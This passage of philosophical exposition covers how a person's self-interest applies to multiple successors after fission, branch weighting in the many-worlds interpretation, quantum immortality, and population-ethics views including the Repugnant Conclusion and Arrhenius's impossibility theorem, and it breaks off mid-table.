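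The spare-key view has an ugly implication when one successor faces suffering. Suppose Lefty will be happy either way, but Righty will be tortured unless Anna pays a small sum. Her best-off successor gains nothing from the payment, so on this view she has no self-interested reason to make it. Yet she has the same continuity with Righty as with Lefty, and most people in her position would be terrified. A defender of the view could make an exception for suffering, but would then have to explain why Righty's pain matters to her if his happiness doesn't.

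A perfectionist can also resist the equalising step. Perhaps a life-branch worth 90 contains achievements or relationships that no number of branches worth 60 can make up for. Gustafsson and Kosonen allow for views like this. Following G. E. Moore, they point out that the value of a combination need not be the sum of the values of its parts, even if each part keeps its own value in every combination. A perfectionist can therefore agree that a second good successor is better for Anna, other things being equal, and still reject Holtug's formula.

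There is therefore a much stronger case that two good successors are better than one than that their benefits should be added up. Addition also leads to an awkward result, a self-interested version of Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. If benefits add up, one successor with a life-branch worth 100 is worse for Anna than 1,001 successors with branches worth 0.1 each, which total 100.1. Holtug discusses a variant in which the successors are happy but barely linked to her. Ten thousand successors, each with a branch worth 100 and a link of strength 0.001, total 1,000, so addition implies that she should prefer them to one equally happy successor who is fully continuous with her.

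Gustafsson and Kosonen reply that a counterintuitive conclusion can be true. They also accept that a long enough life of barely good moments is better than any shorter life of wonderful ones, and they think this single-life version is less counterintuitive than Parfit's original. But someone who lives the long life gets all of its small pleasures, whereas none of the 1,001 successors gets more than 0.1, and Anna has no later stage at which she enjoys the total.

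### A self-interested stake in the far future

If benefits add up, a selfish person might have a great deal to gain or lose in the distant future. In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen ask when effects more than 100 years from now would dominate a person's expected welfare. Their weak standard requires her to expect more years of life after the next century than during it, and their strong standard requires at least 10,000 times as many.

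Stopping ageing could satisfy the weak standard. If people's risk of death stayed at 0.13 per cent a year, roughly the rate for Americans aged 30, they could expect to live for about 770 years. Gustafsson and Kosonen calculate that someone who would otherwise expect 50 more years meets the weak standard if she has more than an 8 per cent chance of benefiting from a treatment that stops ageing. Even a treatment that was certain to work would fall far short of the strong standard, because the period after the first century would be less than eight times as long as that century.

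A simulation might run for much longer, but the multiplied links would limit its value to the person scanned. Suppose each year of the simulation is worth *u* and each year's link to the next has strength *w*, which is less than 1. Then the value of a simulation that never ends is

*uw* + *uw*² + *uw*³ + … = *uw* / (1 − *w*)

If *w* is 0.9, an endless series of good years is worth only as much as nine undiscounted ones. The simulation would have to retain 99.9999 per cent of its psychology each year for all the years after the first hundred, combined, to count 10,000 times as much as the first hundred.

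Branching gets around this limit. A simulation is easy to copy, and on the additive view each copy has a selfish reason to make more copies. If the number of simulations doubled every year while each yearly link stayed at 0.9, there would be 1,024 of them after ten years. Each would count for about 0.35 of a fully linked successor, so together they would count for about 357. The number of simulations grows faster than their links to the original person weaken, so most of the value to that person lies in the far future.

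Gustafsson and Kosonen think that even a small chance of this could dominate a living person's self-interest. It would give her reasons to avoid an early death, fund life-extension research and reduce the risk of human extinction. They add that she should be more willing than other longtermists to accept existential risks from AI, since fast AI progress might bring life extension in time for her.

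These reasons depend on the additive view. If only the best-off successor counts, or if she divides her concern among her successors, a thousand equally happy copies are worth no more to her than one. In the calculation, a very unlikely but enormous gain can also outweigh everything else. Gustafsson and Kosonen defend this result by arguing that people who depart from expected value are vulnerable to money pumps.

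A huge selfish stake does not settle what she should do either. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, recounts Parfit's example of someone who chooses a painful death to save several strangers, knowing that the choice is worse for him. Parfit sees nothing irrational in this choice.

### When successors compete

Ross thinks that concern based on continuity has unacceptable results too. Noonan, who contests Ross's torture cases, quotes his claim that Parfit's view "cannot avoid counterintuitive implications in certain fission and fusion cases" and doesn't dispute it. In one of Ross's cases, which involves repeated fission, everyone ends up worse off than they could have been, given some plausible assumptions about how the benefits to successors combine.

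The problem can arise after a single division. Suppose Lefty and Righty can each either take 4 units of welfare or give the other 6. They can't make an agreement, and one can take while the other gives. Neither is a successor of the other, so Lefty has no self-interested reason to count what Righty gains. Whatever Righty does, Lefty is 4 better off if he takes. If both reason this way, they get 4 each instead of the 6 each they would get by giving. On the additive view, Anna then gets 8 instead of 12.

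Gustafsson and Kosonen reply that this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people who each pursue their own interests do worse than if both had cooperated. On any plausible account of what matters in survival, it is missing from Lefty's relation to Righty's future, so no rule for combining benefits could prevent the conflict. This is a good defence of the additive view against its rivals, but the case is still strange. When people save for old age, their older selves usually have good reason to follow the plan. But each of Anna's successors has a selfish reason to abandon the plan that is most prudent for her to make for them, so she would do well to bind them to it before the operation.

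Fusion, in which two people become one, can also give Anna and her successors conflicting interests. Suppose Lefty and Righty can each expect 10 more units of welfare, but if they fused, the resulting person would be fully continuous with both and could expect 15. Each would gain 5 by fusing. On Gustafsson and Kosonen's rule, Anna counts the fused person's welfare only once, although two chains of continuity lead to it. Before the operation, she would therefore prefer a total of 20 from two separate lives to 15 from one, which gives her a selfish reason to prevent the fusion even though it would benefit both of her successors.

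Yet fusion might also reduce conflict. Simulations that wanted to make more copies of themselves would have to compete for computers to run on. Gustafsson and Kosonen suggest that the simulations could regularly merge and divide again, like beings Parfit imagined who fuse every autumn and divide every spring. Each simulation would then be continuous with everyone who came out of the next merger, so their interests would largely overlap.

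### Deserved punishment

When a person divides, the total punishment deserved might grow, just as self-interest might. Pummer imagines murdering an old woman because she unwittingly cut in front of him at the grocery store. A week later, after he has sincerely repented, a drunk driver hits him, and surgeons transplant the halves of his brain into two cloned bodies. The two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, wake up a hundred miles apart. Does each of them deserve the punishment Pummer deserved?

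Many people believe that a murderer deserves to be made worse off even if he has repented and punishing him would benefit nobody. Pummer combines this belief with two other plausible claims. One is that how much punishment a person deserves can't depend on the mere existence of someone else. The other is that dividing a person can't by itself increase the total punishment deserved.

The three claims conflict. If Lefty alone had woken up, he would have deserved the full punishment, say 20 years in prison. Righty's existence can't change that, so Lefty still deserves 20 years when both wake up. The same is true of Righty, so the traffic accident has raised the total punishment deserved from 20 years to 40.

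Someone who thinks that only the murderer can deserve punishment for the murder might reply that neither Lefty nor Righty is the murderer. They could even claim that the murderer has already suffered something like the death penalty by ceasing to exist. Pummer rejects this because he agrees with Parfit that dividing is at least as good for someone as ordinary survival. Lewis's theory conflicts with the original reply, since it implies that both men occupied the murderer's body at the time of the crime.

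The step from Lefty alone to Lefty with Righty is the one Parfit used, applied to guilt instead of what matters in survival. Anyone convinced by it in Anna's case has some reason to accept it here, and to accept that each man deserves 20 years. But the 40 years are a total across two people, neither of whom deserves 40. Holtug's formula goes further by making the sum part of one person's self-interest.

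Debts don't multiply in this way. If Anna owes a friend £1,000 when she divides, the friend can't fairly collect £1,000 from Lefty and another £1,000 from Righty. How much Lefty has to pay depends on whether Righty exists and has paid his part, even though Lefty's relation to Anna is the same either way. Someone who holds that self-concern is divided among successors treats it more like a debt than like guilt.

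## Self-interest that is shared out among successors

If self-concern is like a debt, Anna has a fixed amount of it, and Lefty's share shrinks when Righty wakes up. On the shared-out view, the value of her future to her is

*S* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ, where *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ = 1

Here *u*₁ is the welfare of one successor and *w*₁ is that successor's share of her concern. The sum looks like Holtug's, except that two fully linked successors divide a weight of 1 between them instead of each having a weight of 1. If *n* successors divide the weight equally, each has a weight of 1/*n* and *S* is their average welfare.

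Sharing out self-interest avoids some awkward results of adding. The 1,001 successors with life-branches worth 0.1 each are together worth 0.1 to Anna, so she prefers one successor with a life-branch worth 100. She also has no reason to give up her undivided life worth 80. Counting the 10 she enjoys before the operation, Split B is worth 10 + (90 + 10)/2 = 60 to her and Split C is worth 10 + 60 = 70.

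But a happy successor can now be bad for Anna. If only Lefty woke up in Split B, her future would be worth 10 + 90 = 100. Righty's life is also good, but because it is worth only 10, it lowers the average and reduces the value of her future by 40. She would again have a selfish reason to bribe the nurse to drop half of her brain.

One reason to think that concern comes in a fixed amount is that anticipation seems to. *Expecting Immortality* (2007), a blog post about splitting like an amoeba, suggests dividing one's expectations evenly between one's future branches, since nobody will experience both lives together. Anna can't look forward to a doubled experience of anything. An additive theorist could reply that she has two separate experiences to look forward to, and that this is better than having one.

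### The caring measure

Philosophers of quantum mechanics have developed the shared-out view furthest. Standard quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for the result of a measurement, such as whether a particle's spin will be "up" or "down". On the many-worlds interpretation, which goes back to Hugh Everett's 1957 work, both results occur, each on its own branch of the universe, and the experimenter has a successor on each branch. Every branch has a number called an amplitude. The square of the amplitude's size is the branch's *weight*, and all the weights add up to one. According to the *Born rule*, which physicists use to predict experiments, the probability of a result equals the weight of its branch.

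It is hard to see what this probability could be if the experimenter knows that every result will occur. Greaves (2003) argues in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* that the experimenter has nothing to be uncertain about. She will see "up" and she will see "down", although no successor will see both. Greaves follows Parfit in thinking that the experimenter should care about each successor as a future self. But Parfit's argument doesn't determine how she should weigh one successor's interests against another's.

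Greaves imagines someone who hates olives deciding whether to sign a form before a spin measurement. If she signs, her spin-up successor will have to eat olives and her spin-down successor will get chocolate. If she doesn't, neither will get anything. Suppose the olives are as bad for her as the chocolate is good. Then she should sign if she cares more about the spin-down successor. Greaves calls these degrees of concern a *caring measure*, and holds that a rational agent cares about each successor in proportion to the weight of its branch. If the spin-down branch has a weight of 0.7, signing is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times as much as the chocolate.

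The caring measure can serve many of the same purposes as probability. Someone who cares about a successor to degree 0.7 should pay up to 70p for a bet that gives that successor £1, just as she would if she thought she had a 70 per cent chance of winning.

### Weighing branches or counting them

Suppose a measurement will produce one branch of weight 0.9 and nine others that share the remaining 0.1 equally. Anna can take a bet that would raise the welfare of her successor on the heavy branch by 10 units and lower the welfare of each of her other nine successors by 5.

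| Rule | Calculation | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Share concern by weight | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 | 8.5 |
| Share concern equally per branch | (1 × 10 − 9 × 5) / 10 | −3.5 |

Both rules divide a fixed total of concern, but Anna should accept the bet on the first and refuse it on the second.

Equal shares seem fairer, because every successor is equally real. Greaves calls this view Egalitarianism and rejects it because there is no definite number of branches. Branches form through *decoherence*, in which parts of a quantum state stop noticeably interfering with one another. Decoherence only approximately determines where one branch ends and another begins, and drawing the lines slightly differently can change the number of branches enormously without changing their total weight. How finely to divide the branches is also arbitrary. Many of the interactions that cause branching depend on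 a particle's position, which varies continuously, so the branches don't come in separate units at all.

Under equal shares, the value of Anna's bet depends on how she describes the branches. If she groups the nine light branches into one, the value is (10 − 5)/2 = 2.5, and she should accept. If she instead divides the heavy branch into 81 parts, each as light as one of the nine light branches, the value is (81 × 10 − 9 × 5)/90 = 8.5. The weighted value is 8.5 however she describes the branches.

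The finer description gives the same answer as weighting because all 90 branches have the same weight. David Deutsch used a similar division to argue that rationality requires the Born rule, and David Wallace refined his proof. They first show that equally weighted branches must matter equally, then extend the result to unequal weights using a measurement that divides the heavier outcome into equal parts. The extension assumes that a rational agent doesn't care how an experimenter carries out a given measurement. Greaves points out that someone who cares about how many successors he has would deny this, because different methods produce different numbers of branches. Calling him irrational for that would beg the question. She thinks we should accept the weight rule as something close to a basic principle, partly because a workable alternative is so hard to find.

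*Three kinds of branching universe* (Wallace 2005, unpublished) adds two practical objections to caring about the number of branches, though Wallace warns readers not to assume that he still endorses the paper. An agent who wanted as many successors as possible would have to keep track of countless microscopic events, such as radioactive decays, that have no detectable effect on her. She would also have to work out how much branching each choice would cause over the whole lifetime of the universe. Wallace compares her to someone who wants to date a person with a prime number of atoms in their body. Nobody could take even a small step towards that goal, so it's doubtful that anyone really has it.

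This is a good objection to wanting more branches for their own sake. It is less effective against someone who worries about a successor in agony on a low-weight branch, since that worry doesn't require counting anything.

Counting branches also gives different answers at different times. Khawaja's *Conquering Mount Everett* describes a case that Wallace used against branch counting in 2012. A first measurement produces an up-branch and a down-branch, and an experimenter then makes a second measurement only on the up-branch. The second measurement raises the share of branches with "up" from one in two to two in three, even though it is unrelated to the first result. Khawaja defends counting by specifying that it should be done when the agent observes the result.

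Surgery raises the same difficulty. Suppose Anna divides into Lefty and Righty, and Lefty divides a year later. Should Righty get half of Anna's concern or a third? Righty gets half if the concern is halved at each operation, which leaves a quarter for each of Lefty's two successors. Righty gets a third if the concern is split equally among the three people alive at the end.

Counting branches and weighting them might give the same answer. Saunders, in *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics*, defends a way of counting on which the ratios of branch numbers match the Born rule and don't depend on anyone's choice of description. Heavier outcomes would then contain more branches, and Anna could accept the bet on either ground. Khawaja disputes the proposal.

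### Why weight should matter

Even if nobody can count branches, it doesn't follow that Anna should care less about her successors on low-weight ones. Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions*, asks what could justify caring less about them. We ordinarily worry little about an unlikely disaster because we are confident that nobody will suffer it. But a successor on a branch of weight 0.01 will certainly exist and will feel any pain that occurs there.

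Price imagines that a shark has bitten off his right leg. Surgeons offer to attach a mirror-image copy of his left leg, and he is willing to accept the small risks. Then he learns that they will copy his whole body, take the leg from the copy, and leave a legless twin complaining in another ward. He is much less happy with this plan, and it wouldn't comfort him to hear that the other ward was on a branch with very low weight.

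He thinks such decisions resemble dividing goods among a group of people. A weighted sum always allows small gains for some to outweigh a terrible loss for another. Anna might reasonably insist that none of her successors fall below some minimum. She might also play a lottery, at a small cost to most of them, so that one would be certain to win the jackpot. Wallace reports a related example from Adam Elga, in which someone would rather be a physicist than a musician but would most like to have some successors of each kind. A weighted average of the two careers can't represent this preference, because the average never exceeds the value of the better career.

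At a conference in 2007, Greaves replied that branching differs from ordinary problems of justice because all the people who gain or lose are *me*. Price answers that decision theory is about what an agent cares about when she chooses, whoever she may become later. Price is right about decision theory, which would allow Anna to care only about her neighbour's children. But it matters to the question of Anna's own interest that all these successors continue her.

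Greaves's reply still doesn't address compensation. If Anna has a painful operation for the sake of a healthier old age, she later enjoys the benefit herself, but a successor in pain on a light branch never gets anything in return from the successor on the heavy one.

Greaves suggests that there is "more of" a successor on a heavier branch, although lighter successors are no less real. Khawaja objects that a successor's brain works the same way whatever the branch's weight, so the successor's pain is just as bad. If weight alone determines how much Anna should care about each successor, she could be required to accept unbearable pain for millions of light successors in return for modest benefits to a handful of heavy ones.

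Greaves admits she can't give a deeper justification, but she thinks ordinary self-interest is no better off. If being the same person over time is just a matter of certain physical and mental links, we might wonder why those links should make a future pain matter to us. Greaves says that self-interest simply is caring about people linked to us in this way. We can add an evolutionary explanation: people without such concern tended to die out. Similarly, people who neglected their heavy branches would have tended to die out on heavy branches. This explanation won't persuade anyone who doubts that weight matters, because it uses weight to measure evolutionary success.

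*The Everett Interpretation* (Saunders 2021) identifies branch weights, the squares of branch amplitudes, with chances. Since people normally care less about harms that have a low chance of happening, this might justify caring less about harms in low-weight branches. But an ordinary low chance of harm is a reason to expect that there will be no victim, whereas a harm in a low-weight branch will have one.

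### Branches where nobody survives

In Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat shares a box with a device that will kill it if an atom decays. On the many-worlds interpretation, the cat survives on some branches and dies on others. According to a University of Manchester page, David Lewis's *How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?* (2004) argues that the cat shouldn't expect to experience being dead, because there is no such experience. It should therefore base its expectations only on the branches where it survives, and so be confident of surviving. Lewis thinks the same applies to us.

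The shared-out formula leads to this conclusion if only successors have weights, because Anna has no successor on a branch where she dies. Suppose a gamble would kill her instantly on branches with a total weight of 0.99 and give her a life worth 100 on the rest, while declining would give her a life worth 80 on every branch. If her concern is divided only among survivors, their total weight rises from 0.01 to 1, so the gamble is worth 100 and she should take it. If the fatal branches keep their weight and are valued at zero, the gamble is worth only 1.

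A defender of the shared-out view will presumably want the fatal branches to keep their share. But applying the same rule to the surgery case gives the wrong answer. If Righty's transplant fails before he wakes up, Anna still survives as Lefty, and all of her concern should go to him. Reserving half for Righty would make a continuation worth 90 count for only 45. The defender therefore has to explain why a branch without a survivor should keep its share when a half-brain without a survivor should not.

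*Why We Shouldn't Pity Schrödinger's Kitty* (2019) recounts Lewis's warning that this kind of immortality would leave us crippled, lonely and deathly ill without ever dying. Death drops out of an agent's expectations but injuries don't, so someone who cares only about the branches where he survives would have to expect an endless decline.

Papineau (2004), in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat*, argues that the difficulties Lewis raises for probability are insubstantial. In another paper, he denies that the closely related many-minds interpretation gives anyone a reason to get into the box with Schrödinger's cat. Wallace is also sceptical, and points out that the gamble could appeal only to someone who would die instantly and cared about nothing except his own feelings. His point is less reassuring here, because a discussion of self-interest has to consider what such a person should do. *The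 Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* accepts that believers in many worlds can reject Lewis's conclusion, but argues that doing so requires methodological and metaphysical commitments that are hard to reconcile with the austere version of the theory that Papineau and Wallace favour.

### Two successors in pain

Equal sharing has a problem even in cases without quantum mechanics or death. Thornley supposes that only Lefty will wake up and that his welfare will be −100. Anna can have Righty wake up too, but then Lefty's welfare will be −180 and Righty's will be −10. The average rises from −100 to −95, so equal sharing implies that she should do this for her own sake. Yet Lefty would suffer far more, and Righty would have a bad life. Thornley thinks, plausibly, that this seems worse for Anna.

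A simpler case makes the problem clearer. Leave Lefty at −100 and add Righty at −10. The average rises to −55, although nobody is any better off and there is one more person with a bad life. (Averaging welfare over a whole population has a similar defect.)

Unequal shares don't solve the problem. In Thornley's case, the change still counts as an improvement if Righty gets more than about 47 per cent of Anna's concern. If he gets only 10 per cent, we can alter the case so that Lefty falls to −109 instead of −180. The result is 0.9 × (−109) + 0.1 × (−10) = −99.1, which again counts as better than −100.

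Anna's choice differs from a coin toss between −180 and −10, which many people would prefer to a certain −100, because the worse result is sure to happen. Someone with her memories and half of her brain will definitely live at −180, and his relation to her will include everything that would matter to her if he were her only successor. Greaves's theory wouldn't help the defender compare the two cases either, because she denies that someone about to divide is uncertain about anything.

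A better defence is to confine the rule to quantum branching. Total branch weight is always one, whatever anyone chooses, and when a branch of weight 0.5 divides, the new branches share that 0.5. Adding a second successor by branching therefore always takes weight from somewhere else, so Thornley's case can't arise. Anna could still face a choice between −100 on each of two equally weighted branches and −180 on one with −10 on the other. But neither option adds a successor, and a person who accepts weights at all could reasonably take the second.

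There is also a practical reason to divide concern among branches. Anna's successors multiply all the time, so if every branch counted in full, she would have a selfish reason to postpone every pleasure until there were more of them to enjoy it. If the branches' weights determine her concern, she can plan a holiday exactly as she would in a world that never branched.

Surgery doesn't divide weight in this way. Lefty and Righty wake up on the same quantum branches, and each has the full weight of those branches. An agent who set her concern strictly by branch weight would have no reason to halve her concern for either of them, and could add up their benefits as Holtug does. She could also agree with Thornley that Lefty's importance to her doesn't depend on whether Righty exists.

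Greaves extends part of her argument to surgery. She remarks that someone about to undergo brain fission, whose two successors would receive cards marked "spin-up" and "spin-down", would have no more reason to feel uncertain than someone about to measure a particle. But her objection to treating successors equally doesn't apply to surgery, because the two patients can be counted.

Wallace argues for equal treatment even in an imaginary universe that splits only once, into two definite branches. An agent has to choose which branch will receive a thousand dollars, and a process then erases every trace of the choice and of which branch was which. Either choice leaves one successor with the money and one without, so she has no reason to prefer one choice to the other. This shows that neither successor matters more to her than the other. Their equal weights could be a half each or 1 each, so anyone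 who thinks Anna should divide her concern between Lefty and Righty still needs a separate argument that she has only a fixed amount to give.

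## The view that every life counts alike

An impartial stranger watching Anna's operation has no self-concern to add up or divide. She only wants to know which outcome is better, regardless of whether Lefty is Anna, a successor of Anna or somebody new. On an *impersonal view*, a life's contribution to value doesn't depend on whose life it is or on whether that person would have existed anyway. Whether this view lets the stranger avoid every puzzle about identity depends on how she ranks populations of different sizes.

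### Anonymity and replication

Impersonal views satisfy *anonymity*, which means that swapping who has which life doesn't change how good an outcome is. Suppose Anna has a life worth 80 and her sister has a life worth 20. The outcome would be exactly as good if they swapped lives. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) builds anonymity into its definition of a population, which records only how many individuals have each level of lifetime welfare. In this example, the population has one life at 80 and one at 20, regardless of which sister has which.

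The record would also be the same if two other people, with lives worth 80 and 20, existed instead of Anna and her sister. So a policy that leads to happier people is better than one that leads to the same number of different, less happy people, even if it is better for nobody. This gives the stranger a direct answer to the non-identity problem. But the stranger has to leave out everything that depends on names, such as a promise Anna made to her sister, until she asks what Anna ought to do.

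A further condition, *replication invariance*, requires the ranking of two equal-sized populations to stay the same if we replace each person in both with the same number of people at that person's welfare level.

A "replica" in this sense is anyone whose life is worth the same amount. If Anna's life is worth 80, a fisherman in Peru whose life is worth 80 is a replica of her, whatever he remembers or believes. This is a different notion from Parfit's Replica on Mars, so someone can accept replication invariance and still doubt that two synchronised duplicates are two subjects.

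Some views violate the condition. Tarsney and Thomas discuss one on which we order people from worst off to best off and give each person less weight than the one before. Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Two people at welfare levels 2 and 6 then have a value of 2.5, while two people at 3 have a value of 2.25. If we double both populations, the unequal one has a value of about 2.6 and the equal one about 2.8. The ranking reverses even though the proportion of people at each level stays the same.

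### What one more life adds

Suppose a population of *n* people has total welfare *T* and average welfare *a* = *T*/*n*. Someone with welfare *w* then joins the population.

| View | Value of the population | What the new life adds |
|---|---|---|
| Total | *T* | *w* |
| Average | *T*/*n* | (*w* − *a*)/(*n* + 1) |
| Critical-level | *T* − *cn* | *w* − *c* |
| Number-dampened | *a* × *g*(*n*) | *a*[*g*(*n* + 1) − *g*(*n*)] + (*w* − *a*)*g*(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 1) |

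Subtracting *a* from the new average, (*na* + *w*)/(*n* + 1), gives the second entry in the last column. On a critical-level view, we subtract a constant *c*, usually positive, once for each life.

The *number-dampened* view, a form of what Thomas Hurka called a variable value view in 1983, is a compromise between the total and average views. It multiplies average welfare by *g*(*n*), which grows with the number of people, *n*, but more and more slowly and never past a fixed limit. A new life adds the gain from having a larger population at the old average, plus its effect on that average.

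For example, let *g*(*n*) be 100*n*/(100 + *n*). When the population is small, *g*(*n*) is close to *n*, so the value is close to total welfare. As the population grows very large, *g*(*n*) approaches 100, so the value depends almost entirely on average welfare.

Suppose ten people each have a life worth 90, and an eleventh joins them with a life worth 1. On the total view, the outcome is better by 1. It is worse by about 8.1 on the average view, by 4 on a critical-level view with the level set at 5, and by about 6.5 on the number-dampened view.

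All four views satisfy anonymity, since none of the formulas refers to particular people. They also satisfy replication invariance. Multiplying a population by *k* multiplies its total and critical-level values by *k* and leaves its average unchanged. On the number-dampened view, populations of equal size have the same *g*(*n*), so the one with the higher average is better both before and after replication.

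A number-dampened ranking of two populations of different sizes can reverse when both are multiplied by the same number. For example, one person at welfare level 10 has a value of 9.9, less than the 18.2 of ten people at level 2. If both populations are a thousand times larger, the values become 909 and 198, so the first now ranks higher.

### Ten wonderful lives or a thousand barely good ones

We can now compare ten people at 90 with a thousand people at 1.

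| View | Ten people at 90 | A thousand people at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 900 | 1,000 |
| Average | 90 | 1 |
| Critical-level, with *c* = 5 | 850 | −4,000 |
| Number-dampened | 818 | 91 |

The larger population is better only on the total view. The same reasoning works however many wonderful lives we start with. Ten billion people at welfare 90 have a total welfare of 900 billion, so any population of more than 900 billion people at welfare 1 is better. This is Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) states it as the claim that for any perfectly equal population with very high welfare, there is a better population in which everyone's welfare is positive but very low.

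Thornley (2023), in *Papers in Population Ethics*, derives the Repugnant Conclusion from two premises. The first is that a life adds value to a population exactly when it is good for the person living it. The second is that enough lives of any kind that adds value can make a population better than any other given population. Avoiding the conclusion while keeping the rest of this framework requires rejecting one of the premises.

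On a critical-level view, the first premise is false. If the critical level is 5, a life worth 1 is good for the person who lives it but makes the population worse by 4. A thousand such lives have a total value of −4,000, while ten lives of agony at −90 have a total value of −950. On this view, it is therefore better for ten people to suffer terribly than for a thousand people to have lives that are slightly good for them. This result generalises to Arrhenius's *Strong Sadistic Conclusion*, that for any population of people with equally bad lives, there is a worse population in which every life is good.

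The average view has a similar problem. If one person at −10 joins ten people at 90, the average falls to 80.9. If ten people at 60 join them instead, it falls to 75. On this view, adding the one bad life is therefore better than adding ten quite good ones. The average also includes people whom nobody can now affect. Whether a couple's child would raise it depends partly on how well off the ancient Egyptians were, so the couple might need to study ancient Egypt to decide whether having the child would make the world better. Jeff McMahan first made this point, and Parfit added the example of the Egyptians.

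Number-dampened views do better when there are few people. Adding ten people at 60 to ten people at 90 raises the value from 818 to 1,250. Spears and Stefánsson (2024) note in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests* that these views avoid the Repugnant Conclusion while still allowing some additions of good lives. This advantage shrinks as the population grows. If 10,000 people live at 90, adding a hundred people at 60 lowers the value from 8,911 to 8,882, which is a larger drop than adding one person at −10 would cause (to 8,910).

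*Critical-range* views use a range of critical levels. One population is at least as good as another only if its value is at least as high at every level in the range. If the range runs from 0 to 5, neither of our original populations is better, because the thousand have the higher value at 0 and the ten have the higher value at 5. This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion without ranking people with good lives below people in agony. But such views often give no ranking where one seems obvious. At a critical level of 5, a population combining the ten people at 90 with the thousand at 1 has a value of −3,150, while ten people at −90 have a value of −950, so the combined population is not better. Thornley, building on work by John Broome, considers this one of the two strongest objections to critical ranges.

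On *lexical* views, the second premise is false. We describe each life with two numbers, one for higher goods such as autonomy and meaning and one for lower goods such as sensual pleasure. Any advantage in higher goods outweighs any amount of lower goods, so no number of lives with only lower goods can outweigh one wonderful life. But a series of slight changes can turn a wonderful life into a barely good one. Thornley points out that at some point in the series, either a single life must be better than any number of slightly worse lives, or the comparison must fail in an almost equally strange way.

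He doesn't think this favours the total view, since views that accept the second premise have a similar problem. If they draw an exact line between good and bad lives, the pain of two extra hangnails can change a long, turbulent life from adding value to subtracting it.

### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

Some philosophers, including Torbjörn Tännsjö, accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit's *Mere Addition Paradox* shows why it is hard to avoid, even for someone not drawn to the total view. The argument starts with ten people at welfare level 90 and adds 10,000 people at level 1. Nobody is worse off and the newcomers are glad to be alive, so the larger population seems no worse. The next step puts all 10,010 people at level 2. The original ten lose a great deal, but total welfare rises from 10,900 to 20,020, everyone is equal and the worst off have gained, so this seems better. Together,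 these judgments imply that a large population at level 2 is no worse than ten people at level 90.

The easiest step to reject is the addition of the 10,000 lives. Arrhenius has therefore looked for theorems that don't depend on it. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, argued that any ranking based on welfare that satisfies three reasonable conditions has at least one of three counterintuitive implications. His 2011 theorem shows that no ranking of populations satisfies all five of these conditions:

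- *Egalitarian Dominance.* If two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.
- *General Non-Extreme Priority.* A slight loss to one person, however badly off, is acceptable if enough other people rise from barely good lives to very good ones.
- *Non-Elitism.* A slight loss to one well-off person is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level.
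- *Weak Non-Sadism.* There is some number of bad lives, at some level, such that adding them is never better than adding any number of good lives.
- *Weak Quality Addition.* Whatever population already exists, there is some group of people with excellent lives, and some number of people with terrible lives, such that adding the first group is at least as good as adding the second together with any number of people whose lives are barely good.

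The last condition is slightly stronger than a ban on what Arrhenius calls the *Very Repugnant Conclusion*. On the total view, ten people at welfare 90 are worse than ten people at −90 plus 2,000 people at 1, since the totals are 900 and 1,100. Someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion might still reject this because she gives extra weight to suffering.

Non-Elitism directly covers only a slight loss to one person. In the proof, Arrhenius applies it repeatedly, person by person and step by step, to show that large losses to any number of well-off people are acceptable if enough worse-off people gain even a little. He uses Non-Extreme Priority in a similar way, and the results contradict the remaining conditions.

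The total view breaks Weak Quality Addition. The average, critical-level and number-dampened views all break Weak Non-Sadism, as the examples above show. An advocate of a critical level might not be very troubled by this. She already believes that adding good lives can make an outcome worse, and may see no reason why adding enough of them couldn't make it much worse. But she still has to accept that adding a thousand people who are glad to be alive is worse than adding ten people in agony.

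*How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) claims that both conclusions can be avoided while keeping the standard axioms of population economics. This claim and Arrhenius's impossibility theorem can both be correct, because avoiding these two conclusions is less demanding than satisfying all of his conditions.

Arrhenius also assumes that a finite number of slight steps leads from any level of welfare to any other. Lexical views can avoid his theorem by denying this, because on these views no number of small losses in lower goods adds up to a loss in higher ones. Thornley blocks this response by restating the theorem's conditions in terms of risk. His versions require only that a slightly higher chance of a loss to one person is acceptable if enough others gain. This is plausible even if some losses are not made up of slight ones.

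### Counting lives after fission

On the total view, the stranger can usually add up the welfare in an outcome without deciding where one life ends and another begins. On a critical-level view, she subtracts *c* once for each life, so she has to count the lives. Suppose Anna would have a life worth 80 without the operation. With the operation, she would have an episode worth 10, and Lefty and Righty would then have life-branches worth 39 each, which adds up to 88.

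| Lives in the fission outcome | Value at a critical level of 5 |
|---|---|
| One life that branches | 83 |
| Two, because Anna's life continues as Lefty's and Righty's is new | 78 |
| Three, because Anna's life ends and two begin | 73 |

Without the operation the value is 75, so dividing Anna is better if the outcome contains one or two lives and worse if it contains three. On the total view, dividing her is better in all three cases, because total welfare is 88 with the operation and 80 without it. Under multiple occupancy, Anna's welfare of 10 would count twice and raise the total, but the stranger can avoid this by adding up the welfare of stages.

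She can't do the same with a critical level. If she subtracted a constant for every stage, the result would depend on how finely she divided a life. She could avoid counting lives by subtracting an amount for each year, but then an extra year that was mildly good for Anna and bad for nobody could make the outcome worse.

Thornley, in *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, argues that this dependence on identity counts against both critical levels and critical ranges. His first case involves a machine with settings from 0 to 1,000. At setting 0 Emile walks in and comes out unchanged. At higher settings the machine replaces more of his cells with those of Leah, a possible person who has never existed, and at setting 1,000 it replaces them all. Thornley compares three outcomes, using a critical level of 4:

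| Outcome | Total view | Critical level, if it is one life | Critical level, if there are two lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decent: Emile has a life worth 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
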